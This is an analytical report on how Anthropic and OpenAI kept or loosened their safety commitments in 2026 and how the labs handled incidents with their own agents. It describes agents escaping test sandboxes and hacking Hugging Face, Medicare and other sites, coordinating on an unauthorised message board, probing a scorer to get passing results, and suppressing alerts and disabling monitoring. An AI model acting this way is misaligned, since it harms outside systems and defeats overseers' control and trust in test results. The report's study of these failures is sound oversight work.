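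Anthropic's main reason was that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace and the world may become less safe. It also acknowledged that a single company probably could not build some of the safeguards it had planned for very dangerous models, such as security that could keep out the most capable states. The new version commits the company to publishing regular risk reports and a list of safety goals.

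This argument has some merit, because a pause by one lab would do little good if a reckless competitor released an equally dangerous model a month later. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. If a lab promises to pause only when it is ahead, the promise doesn't apply when it is level with its rivals or behind them, which is when it has the most reason to cut corners on safety.

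The change had precedents. In a footnote to the 2024 version, Anthropic had said that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. On 14 May 2025, it narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models so that the standard no longer required protection against the most sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model under that standard. To its credit, it applied the stricter safeguards before it was certain that the model needed them.

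OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It promised that it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions limit OpenAI's discretion, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

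Clauses like these allow the least careful lab to free the others from their promises. If xAI released a dangerous model without safeguards, OpenAI could cite that as a reason to relax its own rules, and a third lab could then cite OpenAI.

Both rewrites look more like drift than learning under Barkett and colleagues' test, which considers what prompted a change of rules. OpenAI designed its clause to address rivals. Anthropic's rewrite responded partly to what it had learned about security, but its central argument was also about rivals.

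### From promises to law in California

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that New York law also requires publication. A developer in California can still revise its framework, even to weaken its commitments, if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change.

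Within weeks, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking this law. In February 2026 OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and as a precaution treated it as its first with "High" ability in cyberattacks. The group claimed that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards to keep such a model from deceiving or sabotaging the people in charge of it, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

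OpenAI answered that it was confident it had complied with the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model combined High cyber ability with the ability to work alone for long periods. It did not think GPT-5.3-Codex could work alone for that long.

OpenAI wrote the text itself, so ambiguity is a weak defence. Its reading could still be an honest account of what its staff had intended, and the Midas Project could not examine the model or the internal discussions. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is too small to affect a decision about a major release.

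In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz points to another weakness in California's law. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for the state that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. He infers that a lab can file one document to satisfy the law and keep another that reflects what it really intends to do. If so, the state may not be able to enforce the promises that receive the most attention.

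The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesman replied that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major lab had identified.

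These are allegations, and OpenAI has yet to answer them in court. If the state wins on this point, a lab could be held liable for breaking a safety promise that no law required it to make. That would make existing promises more credible, but it would also give every lab's lawyers a reason to recommend making fewer and vaguer ones.

### The pauses of 2026

Until 2026, people outside the labs had little evidence of what labs would do when caution conflicted with their own interests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an early case. OpenAI had given some of its staff a model that could work for long periods. The model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed, so OpenAI suspended access to it, then used the failures to write new tests and improve its monitoring.

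OpenAI's next pauses disrupted its work more. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, its next flagship model, had reached "Critical" cyber ability, the highest level in its framework. It stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet tighter controls. On 18 August it disclosed a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. When OpenAI began releasing Astra in September, the public version refused advanced requests about cyberattacks.

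In late September OpenAI again paused training and other work with its most capable models, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. The Wall Street Journal then reported that the company had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was permitted to do.

Anthropic also paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks in the summer and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. It had just disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during such tests.

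These decisions delayed products that the labs badly wanted to sell. But most of the decisions followed an incident, when the labs faced angry customers, politicians and journalists, and when continuing might have harmed them more than stopping. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra is more impressive, because OpenAI acted on its own test results before the model reached the public. OpenAI may have had a commercial motive too, since few businesses would pay for an agent that ignores its permissions.

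### Anthropic's six-week delay

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for a slower pace before his company announced its largest delay. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that labs must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm could keep up. The sequel of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

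With the sequel, he announced that Anthropic would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, gives the delay as at least six weeks. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety work by January.

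Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, and is using the time to move more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It has also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

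Amodei called the six-week delay in pretraining substantial, because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will probably lose less ground than that suggests. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), it is continuing smaller-scale research in the meantime, and some of that research will presumably improve the next model.

The delay was also small relative to Anthropic's rate of progress. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, had recently examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even if the delay stopped all progress for six weeks, the company would make as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as it used to make in 92 weeks.

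Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The company had joined the stock market on 19 November, after raising $81 billion. In the essay, Anthropic also said that it was using Claude, its own model, to replace software it had bought from other companies, which may explain the rise. Mynavi News reports that shares in software firms such as Salesforce and Adobe fell that day. Either way, Amodei has less reason to fear that investors will object to caution.

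Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that the announcement came amid growing criticism from AI safety campaigners who had once been Anthropic's closest allies. Delaying a training run was one way to answer that criticism. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether Anthropic could have started the run in November or was already behind schedule, though transferring more than 100 people would be an expensive way to disguise a delay.

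Anthropic is also trying out a shorter wait between models. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make the next one more capable. During that time, it may use the model for safety and security work if it has found the model safe to use internally. The wait is meant to give people time to study each model before it is used to build the next one.

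Amodei wants the law to make all leading labs wait about 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is volunteering to wait less than a quarter of that minimum. The shorter wait is understandable, because a three-month wait would set Anthropic back much more if no other lab waited. It also shows roughly how long one of the more cautious labs will wait when others don't have to.

### Access for outside evaluators

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a lab, with access to its models, data and staff. In his 12 September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them with "employee-like access". Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI that day.

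Within weeks both companies had also signed a weaker promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September. They agreed to internal controls, outside auditors and board committees to supervise safety. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time for a lab to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is normal for security flaws that criminals could use, but it is harder to justify for a finding that would embarrass the lab without helping an attacker.

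OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | It must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff who are not pre-approved |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The work covers less than METR had proposed |
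| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026, a report by the US broadcaster NPR). Ordinary employees can do both, and they learn about many problems from a colleague's message or over lunch.

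Some of the terms for outside evaluation are better than critics allow. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly how the conditions limited their work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something that it can't confirm independently, Apollo needs a formal statement from OpenAI before publishing it, but can disclose a refusal to give one. OpenAI probably wouldn't have agreed to that if it wanted only favourable publicity.

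Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a much shorter, six-week engagement to find out how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. The two organisations plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, with access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate and can give each assessor different terms. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the assessors' own announcements support much of the criticism. METR had written in October that evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would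 be narrower than METR had wanted.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The lack of standards is a fair reason to begin with a pilot, but Altman had not described his pledge as one. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, wrote that he had asked colleagues why outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised it, and that nobody had a good answer.

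According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presented the assessments as support for its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz thinks the assessments may well satisfy the accord but do not satisfy Altman's pledge, which OpenAI's announcement did not mention. He also notes that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. This is the most serious omission for judging promises, because outsiders have no other good way to find out.

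Anthropic has not fully kept its promise either. METR's review of its data and staff produced a finding uncomfortable for the company, which suggests METR had real access. But Mowshowitz concludes that neither lab has given evaluators everything an employee can see, partly to protect trade secrets.

### Whether the promises bind

A cynic could say that labs keep their promises only until doing so puts them at a disadvantage. As its models became more dangerous and its rivals stayed close, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor did. Altman offered evaluators employee-like access when public anger was intense, and two months later OpenAI negotiated narrower access.

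OpenAI's handling of Astra is the best evidence that AI labs' safety commitments affect what they do. OpenAI's framework had defined a Critical level of danger years before any model came near it. When the company could no longer rule out that Astra had reached that level, it restricted work on the model and later limited what the public could do with it. The written rule probably influenced these decisions, which were costly to the company. But OpenAI itself wrote the rule, judged when it applied, and decided which safeguards were enough.

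Anthropic's delay is the clearest case of a lab slowing down without being forced to by an accident, but it is weaker evidence that labs are bound by their promises, because Anthropic had removed the relevant promise in February. The delay shows that Anthropic's current leaders are willing to give something up for safety. They could be less willing if the company fell behind, and their successors might not be willing at all.

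Amodei believes that a careful company can start a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. Altman's pledge supports this view, because it came on the same day as Anthropic's. But the agreements of 16 November suggest that a rival can copy a promise's wording faster than its substance. Amodei also wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

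The evidence so far supports a milder version of the cynic's view. The labs' promises do affect their behaviour, but mostly when keeping them means a few weeks' delay or a restricted product, and when the lab can decide for itself how much it must do. No lab has yet shown that it would keep a promise if doing so meant losing its place at the frontier. Anthropic's decision in January will be a harder test than its announcement in November, especially if a competitor has released a stronger model by then.

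## How AI labs have handled accidents with their own models

In 2026, while labs were training or testing AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves, using tools such as a web browser), some agents broke into the computer systems of companies and governments. These incidents are better evidence of how labs operate than their promises are, because labs have less control over how an accident looks than over how they word a promise. Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI. It failed to act on warnings for weeks before its worst accident, and it took almost a month after discovering another break-in to tell the Australian government about it. It later became much quicker.

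### Who noticed, and how long it took

Two of the incidents have detailed public timelines. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives the dates for the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarises government documents that give the dates for the break-in at a statistics website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

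| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the lab knew | When the victim or the public heard | What the lab halted | Did something similar happen again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models and three organisations | From April | Unclear | By 30 July | Public: 30 July | Outside hacking tests and some training | A fourth case became public in September |
| OpenAI's agents and a German wiki | By June | The wiki's moderators | Probably before the activity stopped | Public: 4 September, from outside researchers | The agents' activity, probably | Yes |
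| OpenAI's agent and Medicare | 19 June | OpenAI, in a later review | By 12 August | Agency: 10 September. Public: 24 September | Nothing at the time, because nobody had noticed | Yes, at a state government in Australia |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | Hugging Face: 20 July. Public: 21 July | The test on 20 July, the main model by 25 July | Yes, though less seriously |
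| OpenAI's agent in a training run | 20 September | OpenAI | By 25 September | Public: by 25 September | The run, then most work with its most capable models | Unclear |

OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare break-in, which happened early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI failed to detect the break-in promptly and did not record it internally until 54 days had passed. It then chose to wait another 29 days before notifying Australia by email, which arrived on 10 September.

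Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling those affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He conceded that it should have told them much sooner. Wanting to check the facts is a reasonable excuse for a few days' silence but a poor one for 29 days, because the agency's website might have had a security flaw throughout that time that a criminal could also find.

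The Australian government was slow too. OpenAI had emailed the public tip-off address of the agency that runs Medicare, and nobody there read the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the country's main cybersecurity officials heard about the break-in nine days after the email arrived. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would also ask why government systems had missed the break-in. Kwon agreed that the agency might never have discovered it without OpenAI's email. In this case the public agency was no better at detecting the failure than the lab that caused it.

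OpenAI did better in the Hugging Face breach once it knew what had happened, telling Hugging Face the same day and the public the day after. But it found out nine days after the break-in began, and Hugging Face had noticed first. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's own data.

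The earliest break-in involving Anthropic's models happened in April and became public on 30 July, at least 91 days later. That is nearly as long as the 97 days it took the Australian public to hear about the Medicare incident, so Anthropic's record on disclosure isn't clearly better than OpenAI's. It would look better if it turned out that Anthropic told the three organisations earlier.

Meta has also said that its AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The Ukrainian news site bzh.life reports in *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* that Google's Gemini gained access to the systems of three companies during a test in May. It describes this as the first known case of its kind, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's incidents in April. These accounts give too little detail to judge how either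 company responded.

### The warnings before the July attack

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. Around 26 May, 46 days before the attack began, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on duty traced the activity to a test of hacking ability and an improvised message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the test.

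On 5 July a second alarm led OpenAI staff to discover that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline that day, made repairs and warned the company that makes the software. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July. Agents were on the public internet again by 8 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began three days later.

OpenAI concedes only that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of the signs could have led it to act earlier. That is fair for the sighting in May, which may have looked like a curiosity among a vast number of training runs. It is too generous for the restart in July, because OpenAI knew by then that its test agents had taken over part of its own systems, and a longer halt would only have delayed measuring a model it did not intend to release.

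Staff had seen the message board in May and again on 27 June, but in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not grasp that it existed, or what it meant. This looks like the structural secrecy that Barkett and colleagues describe, and it resembles the CDC's six-week delay over the contaminated flu virus.

OpenAI also did not monitor its agents with the automatic review system that it already used in its commercial products. When labs test a model's hacking ability, they turn off the filters that make it refuse dangerous requests, because otherwise the test would measure the filters rather than the model, but that is no reason to stop monitoring what the model does. After the attack, OpenAI ran the review system on a set of the agents' records and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The company had therefore watched its customers' agents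 more closely than its own, which had fewer restrictions. NPR notes that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways that its researchers considered important.

OpenAI acted firmly once it understood the incident. It blocked the test entirely on 20 July and cut the test systems off from outside networks. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of unreleased models mainly responsible, and on 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model and those derived from it. On 29 July it shut down another version from the same family that it had overlooked.

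### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files to one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other. Mistakes in the test had made many of the agents' tasks impossible, and those agents had begun to look for ways to get a passing score anyway.

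OpenAI describes agents that were trying to find or steal the answers, but Wijk and colleagues, who investigated the attack, concluded that its main aim was to learn how the automatic scoring worked. The difference matters for preventing another attack. A lab can deal with stolen answers by hiding them better, but if agents work on deceiving the scorer, the lab may not be able to trust its own test results, including the ones it uses to decide whether a model is safe.

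The investigation had strict limits:

- The researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits. OpenAI had planned for two days and invited them back when they pointed out gaps in the data.
- They examined about 1,300 records of agents' work, nearly all from 7 to 13 July. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.
- They could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away from its own researchers as well.
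- OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public. They say that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions, beyond what they note in the text.
- The records were so long that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

The review's most serious limit was its scope. The two sides agreed to leave out how well the safeguards had worked, how far the agents had got into other systems, how OpenAI had investigated, and whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern. The review also did not cover a separate break-in at OpenAI's own infrastructure (Fortune, 2026). It therefore provided an independent account of the models but hardly examined OpenAI's conduct as an operator, which is known mainly from the company's own account.

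Wijk and colleagues disclose that they took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis. They also acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with the labs, and that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future. They say this influenced how they handled the drafting and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. Aviation investigators don't have this worry, because an airline can't decline an investigation or choose which days it covers.

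According to The Decoder, METR had said in July that a fuller inquiry would need to ask whether particular training runs had encouraged the misbehaviour and whether the lab's planned remedies would work, and that this could take weeks or months. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to Altman on 9 September about reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of its failures. The published terms partly support that complaint, although OpenAI did widen the researchers' access when they asked.

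### Incidents that outsiders found

On 4 September, researchers led by Nightingale reported that OpenAI's agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI admitted the next day that it had not disclosed the episode and promised to publish rules for reporting such behaviour.

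Nightingale also found that the posts stopped abruptly after people or systems linked to OpenAI visited the wiki. The researchers took this as evidence that OpenAI's staff had discovered the activity and ended it. If they are right, the company fixed the problem without disclosing it. Spam on an abandoned website does little harm, and a lab can't announce every oddity. But the agents were using the wiki to communicate in ways their developer had not intended, and other labs would have known what to look for if OpenAI had reported this in June.

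OpenAI has since made a much more thorough search for similar behaviour. By early October it was searching about 50 petabytes of data, using around 7,000 processors at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. It had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) specifies that this count covers notices sent by 26 September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that the review goes back to November 2025, so some victims may have waited most of a year to be told.

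Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian inquiry that after the attack on Hugging Face the company had checked "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no break-ins at Australian government websites, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. This counts in Anthropic's favour, but its results would be comparable with OpenAI's only if both companies had run similar agents with similar internet access.

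### A testing contractor's mistake

Some incidents began with a mistake in a test's set-up rather than with an agent escaping. Irregular, a company that tests models for AI labs, told OpenAI on 29 July about tests in which it had asked models to attack a simulated target. OpenAI explains that Irregular had told the models they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had given it to them. In one test, the simulated target happened to share its name with a real website.

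Anthropic announced its three break-ins the next day and also blamed badly configured tests. If the labs were using the same contractor with the same faulty set-up, their incidents had a common cause and are not separate evidence of carelessness at each lab. The timing makes this plausible but doesn't prove it.

Hiring specialists to run the riskiest tests is sensible, but when labs share a contractor, one error can affect them all, and each lab may assume that the contractor has checked the connections. BP and Transocean divided responsibility for the hazards of the Macondo well in a similar way. The lab should remain responsible, because it decides who may use a model without safeguards and can demand proof that a test is sealed off before handing the model over. Specialist knowledge and public ownership don't remove the problem, since the UK government's AI Security Institute had an incident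 in its own tests.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco. His main claims are allegations that no court has tested. According to NPR, Bonta alleges in the complaint that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that his office also claims OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about those incidents.

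The figure of 80 is consistent with the notices to more than 100 organisations, because one incident can affect several organisations and some notices may concern activity too minor to call a loss of control. Until OpenAI publishes a list with dates and consequences, neither number shows how serious the typical case was.

Bonta blames a company culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The quick restart on 7 July is consistent with that accusation, but also with the simpler explanation that staff believed they had fixed the problem. At Boeing, investigators had evidence of schedule pressure from inside the company. No comparable evidence about OpenAI is public yet, though the lawsuit might reveal some.

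The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling. According to the complaint, as quoted by the technology site CyberScoop and repeated by The Vanguard USA, the company answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and heavily edited correspondence. The Associated Press reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

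OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that since July the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and correct its models' misbehaviour. He cited the technical report, the outside investigation, the notices to affected organisations and stronger safeguards, and said OpenAI would keep working with Bonta's office. His complaint that the state had singled OpenAI out is partly fair, because Anthropic, Google and Meta have had incidents too. But it doesn't rebut the charge that OpenAI ignored its own alarms, which would be just as serious if every other lab had done the same.

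According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable the monitoring meant to catch them. Even an honest lab with that problem can't be confident that its list of incidents is complete.

An official of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that the agency was also examining Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. Earlier, a group of state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to stop the tests that led to the July attack until it could show they were safe, and to protect employees who report harmful conduct, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

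### What happens to staff who give warnings

Bonta alleges in his complaint that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. The public evidence is suggestive but incomplete. OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni after he questioned the limits on outside auditors' access, but the timing doesn't prove that it dismissed him for raising those questions.

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company's security was far too weak to keep out foreign spies. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He said the memo was a major reason for his dismissal, which the company denied.

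Resignations can also be mistaken for evidence about a lab's safety culture. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September with a warning that AI could kill everyone. His warning is about where the technology is heading, and someone could believe it and still think that Anthropic listens to its staff very well. The warnings of 26 May and 27 June are better evidence about an operator, because people inside OpenAI noticed specific faults and no one stopped the work in response.

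### Protecting models from thieves

Meta and OpenAI both had security failures in early 2023. In March, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. A hacker also got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details of its technology. OpenAI told its employees and board but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual and had taken no customer data. The New York Times revealed the theft in 2024.

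Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with companies in China. A jury convicted him in January 2026. None of these thieves is known to have taken weights that a lab was trying to keep entirely to itself, but a spy who succeeded would have strong reason to hide it.

The events of July 2026 are worrying for security as well as for accident prevention. By 19 July, OpenAI's agents had gained administrator access to part of its cloud systems and obtained credentials for the service that stores its secrets. OpenAI found no effect on customers' data, but its alarms had not stopped the agents from gaining this access, and a human intruder with the same access might have looked for model weights. Staff also overlooked one version of the model until 29 July, which suggests that OpenAI did not have a complete list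 of where its most dangerous models were running.

OpenAI has since moved the models involved into restricted storage and begun changing the keys that protect them. Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 security problems before its delayed training run. That is also progress, but it implies that a company warning of catastrophe had been working with those weaknesses until this autumn.

### The case for the labs

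OpenAI itself published much of the evidence against it. In its report, it gives the dates of the alarms it failed to act on and admits that staff chose not to stop the test in June. The weapons plants and the Soviet army published nothing comparable about their own accidents for years. Within weeks of the attack, OpenAI also let outsiders read more than a thousand unedited records of its agents' reasoning. It also paid for a search that was bound to uncover further embarrassing incidents.

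OpenAI also changed its behaviour. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that the company now monitors models in real time during training and informs victims before it fully understands what happened. After another break-in, it alerted the government of New South Wales within 48 hours, compared with 83 days for Medicare. Kwon also supported a legal duty to report such incidents.

These incidents have so far done little damage compared with the extinction that the industry's leaders warn about. Nobody has attributed a death to any of them, and OpenAI found no sign that its agent had read patients' records. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

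However, the labs deserve only part of the credit for the lack of serious harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a better test score, and they took what they needed for that. OpenAI had no safeguards that would have stopped them from destroying data or shutting down a hospital's computers if their goal had required it. The company's openness is also less impressive because it usually came after someone else, either Hugging Face or Nightingale, had discovered the problem.

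### Compared with a young NASA or nuclear industry

The checklist's last question is whether a technology gives a careful operator a chance to prevent an accident, and OpenAI had that chance in 2026. Smaller failures came first, more than six weeks passed between the first sighting and the attack, and OpenAI could have stopped the tests without endangering anyone. Perrow might still call this a normal accident, because the agents interacted in ways nobody had planned. But it developed slowly enough for people to intervene, so better management could probably have prevented it.

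The checklist also includes outside oversight, and the labs had almost none. No outside body could inspect the tests beforehand or order OpenAI to stop them after the alarm in June. California's attorney general could demand documents only after the damage had occurred.

Older institutions made similar mistakes in their early years. In January 1967, when NASA was eight years old, a fire killed three astronauts during a launch pad rehearsal. NASA had not classed the rehearsal as hazardous because the rocket held no fuel. OpenAI similarly regarded its tests as routine because it believed they were sealed off. NASA investigated itself, and members of Congress angrily questioned its administrator about an earlier report, which they had never seen, on its contractor's poor work. NASA flew no astronauts for about twenty months after the fire. OpenAI restarted much of its work within weeks, but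 its accident had killed no one.

The nuclear industry's early record on disclosure was worse than OpenAI's. In October 1957, a reactor fire at Windscale in England spread radioactive iodine over the countryside. The British government published a summary of the inquiry and kept the full report secret until 1988.

These comparisons can show whether labs respond to accidents better than their predecessors did, but not whether they have fewer accidents. That would require knowing how many agent runs could have caused one. OpenAI had reviewed billions of agent runs by August, according to Information Age, but most were probably exercises with little chance of affecting anyone outside the lab. If 80 incidents had occurred in two billion runs, the overall rate of one in 25 million would probably understate the risk from runs that could affect outsiders.

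The hacking test in July looks very different. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so if there were 20,000, about 3.5% joined the attack. The agents also influenced one another, so they can't count as 20,000 independent trials. A reactor-year is a crude unit, but it let outsiders compare operators. For agents, the nearest equivalent would be the hours they spend on tasks where a containment failure could reach someone else's systems, broken down by model capability and by which safeguards are on.

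## What governments can do with frontier AI today

Whether governments can handle frontier AI depends on the computers, staff and legal powers they have now, since the people who ran the weapons plants retired long ago. A government might train, test, guard or use a model, or order a lab to stop, and being able to do one of these jobs shows little about whether it can do the others. Most of the public evidence comes from the United States and Britain.

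### Computing power for training

The US Department of Energy owns some of the world's fastest supercomputers. Since November 2025 it has led the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, which supporters have compared to the Manhattan Project. The first machine dedicated to the mission, Lux, opened at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee in November 2026. TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* reports that Lux has slightly more than 4,000 AI chips. About half of its computing time goes to the Genesis Mission and the rest to the chipmaker AMD, which partly paid for it, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500*.

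In 2025 xAI already had a cluster of about 200,000 chips. Outside researchers estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released that July, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Lux can do at most 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic that suits AI. If training used 35% of that maximum, Lux would do 7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and need roughly 2.3 years for the same training. The same method gives these times for other machines:

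| Machine | Approximate number of AI chips | Time to train a model like Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis's half of Lux | 2,000 | 4.5 years |
| All of Lux | 4,000 | 2.3 years |
| El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore | 44,000 | 6 months |
| xAI's cluster in 2025 | 200,000 | 6 weeks |

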